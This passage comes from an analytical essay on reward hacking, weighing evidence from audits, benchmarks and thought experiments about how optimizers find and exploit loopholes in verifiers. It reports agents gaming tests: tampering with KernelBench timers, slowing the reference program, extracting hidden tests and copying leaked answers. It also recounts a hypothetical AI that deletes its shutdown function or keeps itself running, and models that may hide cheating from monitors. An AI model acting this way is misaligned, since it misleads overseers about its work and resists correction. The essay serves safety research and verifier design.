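Even the higher figure may partly reflect the set-up. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that a crude word-counting program could separate the original hacks from other runs almost as well, because the instruction to cheat was still in the transcript. Bercovich and colleagues had also made a cleaned version, with the agents' references to hacking rewritten. Belenky and colleagues' filter still flagged 34% of those transcripts for mentioning the instruction to cheat, although they had tuned it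 to flag too many rather than too few. An agent that cheats without instructions leaves no such clues, so the audit's judge may be less accurate on ordinary runs.

### The other 84%

The auditors did not hack 84% of the tasks. It is tempting to conclude that most verifiers are sound, but the audit was too small for that. More than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks is an average of about 21 attempts per task. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular loophole, 21 attempts will all miss it about 11% of the time. With a one-in-a-hundred chance they miss it 81% of the time, and with a one-in-10,000 chance they almost always do. (This treats the attempts as independent and evenly spread, which they probably weren't.)

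Most of the loopholes found were easy to exploit. In the second stage, 58% of attempts on the confirmed tasks were successful hacks. An audit of this size will find such loopholes but miss nearly all the rare ones.

The agents also did not always follow the instruction to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 did the task honestly in 42% of its second-stage runs, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an agent passes honestly, the auditor can't tell from that run whether the task had a loophole.

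However, 84% of the tasks withstood about 20 attempts by strong models that were trying to cheat, so capable agents can't always break a verifier quickly. The audit is evidence against premise 2 if the premise means that a strong optimizer finds a loophole in any task within a few tries.

An optimizer in training doesn't need a loophole in every task, though. If 16% of tasks are hackable and a developer picks 25 at random, the chance that none of them is hackable is only about 1%, and real training sets contain far more than 25 tasks. The developer can have the tasks reviewed first. Terminal-Bench's maintainers, for example, revised 28 of its 89 tasks after community comments. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which builds on the revised version, claims only that this version has fewer unknown loopholes than the original. Its method plants known loopholes and records how often agents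 use them, which avoids having to count the unknown ones.

### How repeated attempts find rare loopholes

Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular hack each time it tries a task. The chance of seeing the hack at least once in the audit's 21 attempts is about 0.2%. In 100,000 attempts, the model would be expected to find it ten times, and the chance of at least one success is above 99.99%. Testing can therefore easily miss a loophole that is almost certain to turn up in training.

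Reinforcement learning then makes the hack more common. If each round of training doubled the odds that the model uses the hack, its use would grow from one attempt in 10,000 to more than half of all attempts in 14 rounds. The actual rate depends on the training method, but this kind of growth is much faster than discovery by chance.

How fast a hack spreads also depends on how well the model does without it. Many training methods reward an attempt by how far its score exceeds the average for the same task. If the model passes honestly nine times in ten, a hack that always passes beats the average by only 0.1. If the model almost never passes honestly, the hack beats the average by nearly 1, so the push towards it is about ten times as strong. Loopholes are therefore most dangerous in tasks the model can't yet do.

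*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a very small language model in six toy environments. Without countermeasures, training settled on a high rate of hacking. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce that result because they wanted hacking to study. The experiment therefore confirms that training can amplify a hack, but it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

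The chance of finding a loophole also depends on how many of the 100,000 attempts are made at a task that has it. If a developer spreads them over 1,000 tasks, each task gets 100, and a one-in-10,000 hack that works on only one task has about a 1% chance of appearing there. The chance is much higher when tasks share a verifier, because an attempt at any of them could uncover a loophole that the agent can then use on the rest. For example, the 100 KernelBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues used all measure speed with the same timing function. An agent can replace that function with one that always returns zero, which makes its program seem infinitely fast on any of the tasks. By contrast, the hacks that Bercovich and colleagues catalogued were specific to individual tasks.

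A learner can also reach a rare solution in stages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, on how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. In his account, the system keeps trying new strategies and building on the ones that work, so that millions of small discoveries add up to something no human player had thought of. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own.

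The same process can greatly shorten the search for a loophole. Suppose a hack takes four steps, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. The chance of finding all four at once is one in 10,000. If every step raises the score a little, the model can learn them one at a time and may need only about 40 attempts. A verifier that gives only a pass or a fail doesn't allow this, unless the steps happen to be useful for something else.

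Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, and they conclude that such behaviour is commonplace. The collection shows how varied the behaviour is, but it can't give us a rate, because people remember and submit the cases that surprised them, and nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened.

### Planning instead of guessing

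So far we have assumed that each attempt has a fixed chance of finding a loophole. This describes Anderson's random testers, and also a weak agent that tries things mostly blindly. A capable model can improve its chances by reading the task, working out what the verifier must be measuring, and identifying which parts of that measurement it can influence.

One KernelBench task asks for a fast program for pooling, a routine calculation in image processing. The reported speedup is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the agent's program. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, agents that could read the verifier's code noticed that they could inflate the speedup by slowing down the reference program, a less obvious cheat than making their own program's running time look short. They searched the computer's memory for the reference program and altered it to do pointless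 extra calculations before each timed run, which gave a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

A random change to a program would practically never produce this. The idea is fairly natural once an agent has thought about the fraction, and Zhong and colleagues accept that an agent could have reached it without seeing the code. None did in 49 attempts without the code, while agents with the code found it twice. These numbers are too small for a reliable comparison, but they suggest that the chance of finding a loophole depends heavily on what the optimizer knows and how well it reasons. A loophole that one model finds once in 10,000 attempts may therefore be one that its successor finds once in ten.

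A developer who has seen no hacks in a million attempts by random search can be fairly confident that the next thousand will contain none. If a better model takes over the search, those earlier attempts give her much less reason for confidence.

### Hacking by current models

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that it could not settle how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR measures capability by a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

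When METR counted the cheating runs as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, about 24 times as much. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

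Leaving out the cheating runs worked badly because every usable run on several of the longest and most informative tasks involved cheating, so no data remained for those tasks. We would expect this if hacks spread most where honest success is rare, although METR's data do not show how the model learned to cheat.

The examples in METR's post look more like planning than luck. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An agent that can do this can learn about the verifier even when the verifier's code is hidden, so secrecy may protect the designer less than the audit's set-up suggests.

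METR had already revised the collection of tasks in January, when it changed or removed some partly because they were easy to hack, but the model still found more loopholes. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and of its own prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

In later tests, some models were far more likely to cheat than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least likely to cheat, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Models from Google, DeepSeek and xAI were between 75% and 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's authors, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work"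 can sometimes make cheating less likely.

The security company Gray Swan also found large differences between models across 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 11% in the other test, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

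All the models in each comparison had the same kinds of loopholes available, so the differences mostly reflect whether a model uses a loophole, and only partly whether it could find one. Some of the most capable models cheated least. Premise 2 therefore needs to distinguish between a trained model, which may leave a loophole alone, and the training process, which reinforces any behaviour that scores well. A model's restraint benefits its users, but it is little evidence of how safe it would be to train the model further on a flawed verifier.

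Low rates are also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. Mazeika raised the same worry about models that know someone is monitoring them during training. Even if 0.8% is the true rate, it is 80 times the one-in-10,000 chance in the earlier calculation. At that rate, 100,000 attempts at tasks with loopholes like Gray Swan's would produce about 800 hacks for training to reinforce.

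## Patching loopholes one at a time

Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that closing the known loopholes leaves others. The best-known argument for this premise is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. It appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference site Arbital about how to make AI systems do what people intend.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

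Yudkowsky imagines programmers who build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin. Once the AI is a little smarter, it plans to administer cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new one. They penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do that, and later to pay humans to do it. When they block those routes too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit, it discovers that it could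 alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

The AI starts with a scoring rule U₁, under which plan X₁ scores highest. The programmers dislike X₁ and add a penalty P₁, which gives a new rule U₂. At first the best plan under U₂ is harmless. Then the AI becomes able to consider more plans, and one of them, X₂, scores well for the same reason X₁ did but does not trigger P₁. The programmers now need a second penalty, P₂, and the cycle repeats.

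Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 95, five other drugs between 80 and 90, and jokes 20. A penalty of 100 on heroin reduces its score to 0, and the AI switches to cocaine. The AI switches to jokes only after the programmers have penalised all seven drugs. Raising the penalty on heroin to 2,000 would achieve nothing more, because a penalty of 100 is already enough to make the AI switch.

The programmers, though, only have to block the bad plans that score higher than the best honest one. If jokes scored 92, the programmers would only have to block heroin and cocaine. With a pass-or-fail verifier, they would have to block every trick that passes, since it would score as much as honest work.

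Yudkowsky expects the cycle only under certain conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, so that when we block one plan, it can move on to a similar one. The domain must also be rich, meaning it has too many neighbouring plans for us to be sure we have described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because if we forbid a program to play in the centre, we can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre.

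The remaining condition is that we can't state exactly what we value in the domain. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because the rules define exactly which final positions count as a win, even though human players often can't identify the winning move. A program can aim at those positions, so nobody has to keep patching a definition of good play. But an exact goal doesn't help if the search is poor. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If we forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

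The virtual-display task falls somewhere between chess and human happiness. A person can define a working display, but an agent that controls the whole machine has many ways to change what a check reports.

Arbital's companion article *Patch resistance* describes a case that doesn't depend on human values being complicated. Programmers write a shutdown function into an AI, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more of its goal while running. When the programmers penalise the deletion, the AI writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise it for running after a shutdown, it builds another system to continue its work while it is off. All three plans are attractive because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

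The same article compares patching with an episode in the history of AI. Burglars set off burglar alarms, but so do earthquakes, so a program that learns of an earthquake should no longer infer a burglary from the alarm. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic had to keep adding special cases. Causal models, which represent what causes what and with what probability, later produced the same inferences compactly. Arbital uses the comparison to warn that patches multiply when the tool can't represent the structure of the problem. In this case, the patching ended once somebody found the right structure.

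Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the argument but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise an explicit goal minus a few ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Developers have since done something fairly close to that in training. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes models that copied answers left in their environments. On some programming tasks they retrieved the fix from the project's version history, and on others they recovered the code from build folders, packaged archives or software caches. In one early run, this happened in 12% of all attempts at a set of tasks called CodeWorld, and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The same answer was available in all these places, so if the developers had deleted only one copy, a model could have used another. They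 removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, suggested treating the patches as examples. In his illustration, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and she has to forbid that too, followed by red vases and black ones. A person would have understood much earlier not to break any vases. If the robot could work out what the patches had in common, a few of them might cover many unlisted cases. Armstrong hoped a system might even infer restrictions very different from its examples, but he left open whether that was possible.

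The idea works best when the designer's intended rule is simpler than the alternatives, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than any account of why they press it, and a system that looks for the simplest rule may adopt that one instead.

Yudkowsky argued that a set of labelled examples would probably not cover everything people care about. "Poisonous" is one word to a person, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated. That objection was stronger when programmers expected to supply every concept themselves. Language models learn many human concepts from text, and the earlier tests of GPT-5.4 as a monitor showed that they can recognise a lot of cheating.

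Detectors do not recognise all kinds of reward hacking equally well. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a detector on one kind and tested it on others. The detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector transferred fairly well between sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and padding answers, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from cheating on programming tasks. This is roughly what we would expect if detectors generalised to similar hacks but not much further. The hacking itself spread more readily. Training a model only to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 59%.

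Armstrong's proposal also needs something to enforce the general rule. If the optimizer infers the rule but the metric still contains only the individual patches, training will reward the optimizer for ignoring the rule. If the verifier infers the rule, the rule becomes part of the metric and may have its own loopholes.

### Patching 72 systems of rules

Yudkowsky noted that people behave similarly. When a profitable practice becomes illegal, they very often switch to a similar one that barely stays within the letter of the law. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated systems of rules. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented but realistic institutions with planted loopholes. The last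 20 move those institutions to fictional settings, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real ones.

In each round, a fairly small language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches so far, and writes six plans for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, works out which actions each plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. The other plans get more reward the higher they rank within their group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Training uses these rewards to update the first model. Gemini-3-flash then writes a patch in plain English for every successful exploit and adds it to the rules for the next round. A standard run lasts ten rounds, or 60 plans.

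On the historical regulations, the trained model's plans matched an average of 61% of the patches that the authorities adopted. About 91% of its strategies matched at least one patch.

The 61% is less dramatic given that the untrained model matched 54% when it wrote 60 plans without seeing any new patches, so most of these loopholes were easy to find. When the untrained model saw the growing list of patches, it matched only 43%. The patches on their own seem to have hindered the search, and training more than made up for that.

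The model had probably seen some of the historical loopholes before, since they came from news reports, forums and policy documents. But it also found 52% of the loopholes planted in the fictional worlds, so memory can't explain everything. Training gave no advantage there, since the untrained model found 61% in a single pass. Liu and colleagues explain that each planted system has its weakness in one place, leaving little else to find, while real regulations have several weaknesses that interact.

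In the airline case, the model had to reach a destination as cheaply as possible under an airline's ticket conditions. One of its plans combined buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, taking only carry-on luggage so that no suitcase would travel on, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. That plan matched nine of the ten historical amendments. A broad plan can match many amendments at once and so raise recall, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judge may be too generous to broad plans. In a check against human annotators, the judge agreed with the adjudicated human answer on 93 of 100 pairs.

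For American drug patents, the experiment's simulated patches came in the same order as the real ones, then went on to restrictions that Congress has only debated. Liu and colleagues describe the matching order as a tendency that need not hold elsewhere. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, brand-name manufacturers could delay a generic competitor with repeated 30-month stays, until Congress limited them to one stay per generic application in 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to settlements in which a brand-name company pays a generic one to delay its product. Bills against further tactics, such as moving patients to a slightly changed product, were still not law in 2026. This history is a fair example of premise 3, since the patching has gone on for more than 20 years and has not ended.

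### Higher penalties and longer runs

Regulators often respond to evasion with bigger fines. Liu and colleagues tested this by multiplying every penalty in the scoring criteria by a factor between 0 and 20, while leaving the rewards alone. In the social-media system, for example, the penalty for a suspended account rose from its normal 100 points to 2,000 at the highest setting. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of historical loopholes that the model found, and it still found most of them at 20 times the normal level. A likely reason, as in the drug example, is that a good loophole doesn't trigger the penalty, so raising the penalty doesn't deter its use.

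Liu and colleagues also extended five of the historical cases from 10 rounds to 100. The table gives their results, with rounds numbered from 0.

| System of rules | Distinct loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans passing in the last round | Historical patches matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
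| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

Scores levelled off while the number of loopholes kept rising. In the airline case, the model never beat the best score from its first round, but by the end it had found 65 distinct loopholes. The patches stopped it from improving on its early exploits, and by the last round almost none of its plans passed. So patching helped if the designer cares about how much harm each loophole does.

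Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic, because many later plans kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed only the wording to adapt to the patches, as in the drug-patent and credit-card cases. They attribute this to the patches, many of which targeted the visible terms of the score rather than what made the exploit work.

The airline case illustrates the difference, although the patches here are invented. The trick works because a flight to a distant city sometimes costs less than a flight to the hub where passengers change planes. A patch that bans "hidden-city ticketing" leaves that price difference in place, so the next plan might use a flexible itinerary with the option of ending the journey early. To close the loophole, the airline would have to change its prices or charge passengers for the flight they actually took.

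Liu and colleagues also pooled the strategies from several search methods, closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds, and measured how long the exploits survived. The trained model's exploits survived markedly longer than those from an evolutionary search, which bred new plans from old ones, even though both kinds needed about the same number of patches when each exploit was judged separately.

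When Liu and colleagues asked the model to criticise its own exploits, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did well on exploits with an obvious legal or ethical problem but missed many that relied on procedural ambiguity or on several rules interacting. This is discouraging for Armstrong's proposal, because a system that can't recognise an exploit will struggle to learn what exploits have in common. A stronger model might do better, but Liu and colleagues tried only four other open models, all small, and no closed frontier model.

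The institutions in SocioHack are simulations, and Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage. Human annotators agreed with the simulator's interpretation of a plan in 90% of their judgements. The count of loopholes may include some harmless plans, because a strategy that matches no known patch could be either a new loophole or legitimate business. Liu and colleagues also tested a narrow range of defences, which included patches, penalties, refusals, self-criticism and several adjustments to training, but not formal checks of the rules, human experts looking for weaknesses, or monitoring after the rules take effect.

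A language model wrote every patch, working from one exploit at a time, which is the most important limit on the evidence for premise 3. The long runs are therefore good evidence that hasty patching does not end, but weaker evidence about patching by a legislator or engineer who stops to ask why an exploit works.

### Patches that reject honest work

Yudkowsky's programmers also had to word their ban on giving people drugs without consent so that the AI would not try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. Any patch can fail by letting some bad work through or by rejecting good work. The SocioHack patches may have forbidden a lot of honest conduct, but Liu and colleagues report no measure of this.

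Software benchmarks give a better idea of how often it happens. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and has it fix the code. Hidden tests, mostly written by the people who made the original repair, determine whether the fix passes. OpenAI knew some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

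OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what that review missed. OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and they found serious defects in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the problem description did not require. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three.

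OpenAI called the tests in the first group "narrow" and those in the second "wide", but both kinds reject correct answers. A reader could easily misread "wide" as meaning that a test accepts too much. The audit does not show how many tests accept wrong answers, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model often failed, and a test that accepts wrong answers makes a task easier to pass. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 defective tasks are 16% of the full benchmark of 500, of which 362 were not audited.

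Overly strict tests can also reward models that have already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for, so an engineer working only from the description would probably have failed. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

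OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in 2026, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of them for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

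Most of the defect types in this second audit again penalise good work. Some tests demanded particular implementation details, some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and some descriptions were misleading or contradicted the tests. The exception was low coverage, where the tests checked too little and an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, which was the largest disagreement between them. A missing test may be harder to notice than an unfair one, because it doesn't produce a failure for anyone to investigate. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed some tasks with this defect.

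Adding tests is the natural way to fix low coverage, but each new test may check for something that isn't in the description. Careless patches can therefore strengthen the incentive to exploit the loopholes they miss. Suppose each patch wrongly rejects 1% of honest solutions, independently of the others. After 58 patches, the number in the drug-patent run, only 56% of honest solutions would still pass. A model whose honest solutions used to pass nine times in ten would now pass about half the time. A remaining hack that always works would then beat the average score by 0.5 instead of 0.1, so training would push the model towards it about five times as hard.

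Some developers now look for both errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes AI judges that check suspicious successes for whether the model exploited a gap in the tests, or whether the hidden tests relied on assumptions the task did not support. Other judges investigate tasks that no attempt has solved, since the cause may be a vague description, a broken environment or a grading error rather than real difficulty.

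### Trial and error in narrow domains

Patching has sometimes been good enough. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. Knox and colleagues suspected that the designers had already removed them. The researchers behind eight of the publications described how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of things such as speed and collisions, trained a car, watched what it did, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. If a car had driven in circles to collect points, they would have seen it and changed the reward.

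Less conspicuous errors survived. One team noticed that its reward led the car to always steer for the centre of the track, even where another line would have been better. Knox and colleagues also compared two journeys under nine of the reward functions. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score. The designers could easily have missed this, since a car that has learned to drive reasonably well scores more by arriving than by crashing. The error would matter when the car should not set out, for example in severe weather.

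Knox and colleagues warned that a reward tuned this way might fit only the conditions of the trials. They suspected that designers typically train the final car for longer than the cars used for tuning, which gives it more time to find a loophole the designers never saw.

In a more recent case, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes patching coding environments until an AI agent assigned to hack them could find no exploit in any. The patches included removing traces of the solution from the environment. Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of this kind, which break an environment's constraints, from gaming a reward that describes the task badly. Leaked solutions may be easier to eliminate than flaws in a reward, because one machine has a limited number of places where a finished solution could be. But the search for leaks ended when one particular agent could find no more, and Arbital warns that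 whatever developers patch until it works at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

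## Defences that do not require finding every loophole

A designer who patches only the loopholes that her testers have found is vulnerable once an optimizer searches better than they do. Anderson considered how software makers might avoid the same problem. One fix might remove many critical bugs at once, or engineers might make the critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. A designer can also try to ensure that one loophole isn't enough, or limit how hard the optimizer searches. When these defences work, they also protect against loopholes that nobody has found.

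### Removing a whole class of flaws

Anderson's example of a class of bug was the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a temporary store than it can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who chooses the extra data carefully can take control of the program. Anderson wrote that if half of the critical bugs were stack overflows, a new compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine code) might remove them all.

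Halving the bugs would not help much in his own model. The attacker would find one every two years instead of one a year, and one friend with as much spare time would restore the original rate. Removing a whole class of flaws helps more, but the attacker can still use the flaws outside it. Even if the class makes up 70% of the flaws and a fix removes all of them, the attacker needs only about 3.3 times as many hours as before.

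Stack overflows are a type of memory error. Memory errors accounted for over 60% of the high-severity vulnerabilities in Google's Android operating system, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*. Google now writes much of Android's new code in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. A Rust program also stops if it tries to write outside the space it has. Neither protection requires programmers to know where the errors would have been.

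*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. The number of memory vulnerabilities had already fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in C and C++, Android's older languages.

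One flaw is a small sample, but if flaws turn up at random, the true average could be at most about 5.6, which would still be roughly 900 times fewer per line than in C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people have been searching the C and C++ code for longer and some flaws in the Rust code may not have been found yet.

A fix of this kind also reduces the number of new flaws. In the earlier version of Anderson's model, where programmers added 10,000 flaws a year, the attacker still found about one a year that the defender didn't know about, even when both sides tested faster. If programmers added only ten a year, the program would eventually settle at 1,000 flaws, and at the original testing speed the attacker would find one unknown to the defender about every thousand years. The change didn't slow Google's programmers down. Vander Stoep writes that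 Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and that the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

Some loopholes in metrics share a cause. With both the forged xrandr and the altered KernelBench timer, the agent changed something that the verifier then relied on. A verifier that keeps its tools and clock out of the agent's reach is immune to both tricks, and to similar ones that nobody has thought of. A single defence may also work against leaked answers. If a developer builds the environment only from files that existed before anyone wrote the solution, she doesn't have to search for every copy of it.

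Other loopholes come from the score itself, and the comparison with Rust does not apply to them. A compiler can check memory safety without any information about the program's purpose, but a tool would need a specification of the designer's intention to reject every score that departs from it.

### Leaving less to defend

A small critical core can greatly reduce the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses. In Anderson's original example, that number averages 0.99 after the first year. If only 1% of the 35 million lines can let the attacker in, and both sides test only those lines, it drops to 0.37. If only 0.1% of the lines matter, it drops to about 0.00005. The attacker still finds about one flaw a year in each case, but the defender tests the smallest core so thoroughly that she has almost certainly found it too. The gain is smaller if some flaws are much better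 hidden than others, as in the law that Brady and colleagues derived. The number then falls only in proportion to the size of the core, to about 0.001 when 0.1% of the lines matter.

Anderson doubted that software companies would build such a core, because it would make applications harder to write and the platform less attractive to developers. A metric designer doesn't have to attract developers, but her task may be one that no small verifier can check.

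Android has a partial defence of this kind. An operating system needs some code that the compiler cannot check, such as code that communicates with hardware, so Google can't ban it. Rust makes programmers mark this code as unsafe, and it amounts to about 4% of Android's Rust. Reviewers can concentrate on those 200,000 lines. If they had as many memory vulnerabilities per line as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200, but Google found one.

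If the core is small enough, a proof can replace testing. The programmer states the requirement mathematically and writes a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A proof checker then confirms each step.

A proof that a program meets its specification guarantees only what is in the specification. Suppose the designer wants a program that sorts lists, and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet this requirement. She also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Together, these two conditions rule out every wrong answer. A proof therefore moves the search for loopholes from the program to its specification. This is a great improvement when the specification is as short as the one for sorting, but nobody knows how to write one for a task such as summarizing a dispute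 fairly.

The designer can also shrink the space of strategies by listing the actions the optimizer may take and forbidding all others. This rules out actions the designer hasn't thought of, which a list of banned actions would leave open to an optimizer looking for the nearest unblocked strategy.

For the virtual display, the verifier could accept only one configuration file from the agent. It would copy the file to a fresh machine with the genuine driver, start the display there and run its own copy of xrandr. The designer would not need to know about the empty packages, the dummy process or the forged tool, because they would stay on the old machine.

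The drawback is that an agent that got a display working with a different driver would fail. Permitted lists tend to reject good work. That may be better than letting bad work through, as banned lists tend to do, because an honest failure gives someone a reason to investigate. A permitted list can also be much less restrictive than it looks. If the configuration file can name a program to run at start-up, an agent allowed to write that file can do almost anything.

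### Making an intruder pass several checks

Premise 4 was that one loophole is enough to defeat the metric. The equivalent claim about computer networks is often false, because an intruder who has got past one defence usually still has work to do. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drew on intrusions that their team at the defence company Lockheed Martin had observed between 2004 and 2010. They divided an intrusion into seven steps, which they called a kill chain:

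1. Reconnaissance: the intruder picks targets, perhaps from a list of conference speakers.
2. Weaponization: he hides malicious code in something like a PDF.
3. Delivery: he gets it to the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a flaw in the software or a mistake by the user.
5. Installation: it sets up a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: it contacts a server from which he can give orders.
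7. Actions on objectives: he takes what he came for.

An intruder who has to complete several steps fails if any one of them fails. The defender still has to deal with every route, because the intruder needs only one on which every step works. Hutchins and colleagues' conclusion that such intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders" is therefore too strong as a point of logic. But one barrier can block many routes. Stolen data has to leave the network however the intruder got in, so a control on outgoing traffic can stop him even if he used a flaw that nobody else knows about.

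Hutchins and colleagues also rely on intruders reusing their tools to save money. In their example, defenders block an attack in December and discover that it contained a previously unknown exploit. In March, the intruder gets past the earlier detection with a new delivery method but uses the same exploit, which the defenders now know. An AI agent that can easily write new tools for every attempt has less reason to reuse old ones. In training, however, a hack that works becomes more frequent, so the designer gets many chances to notice it.

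The security specialist Richard Bejtlich makes a similar argument about detection in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). He points out that the defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding. The more machines the intruder takes over, the more signs he leaves. Bejtlich adds that detection depends on how much the defenders can see, and that security teams often don't control the computers they protect.

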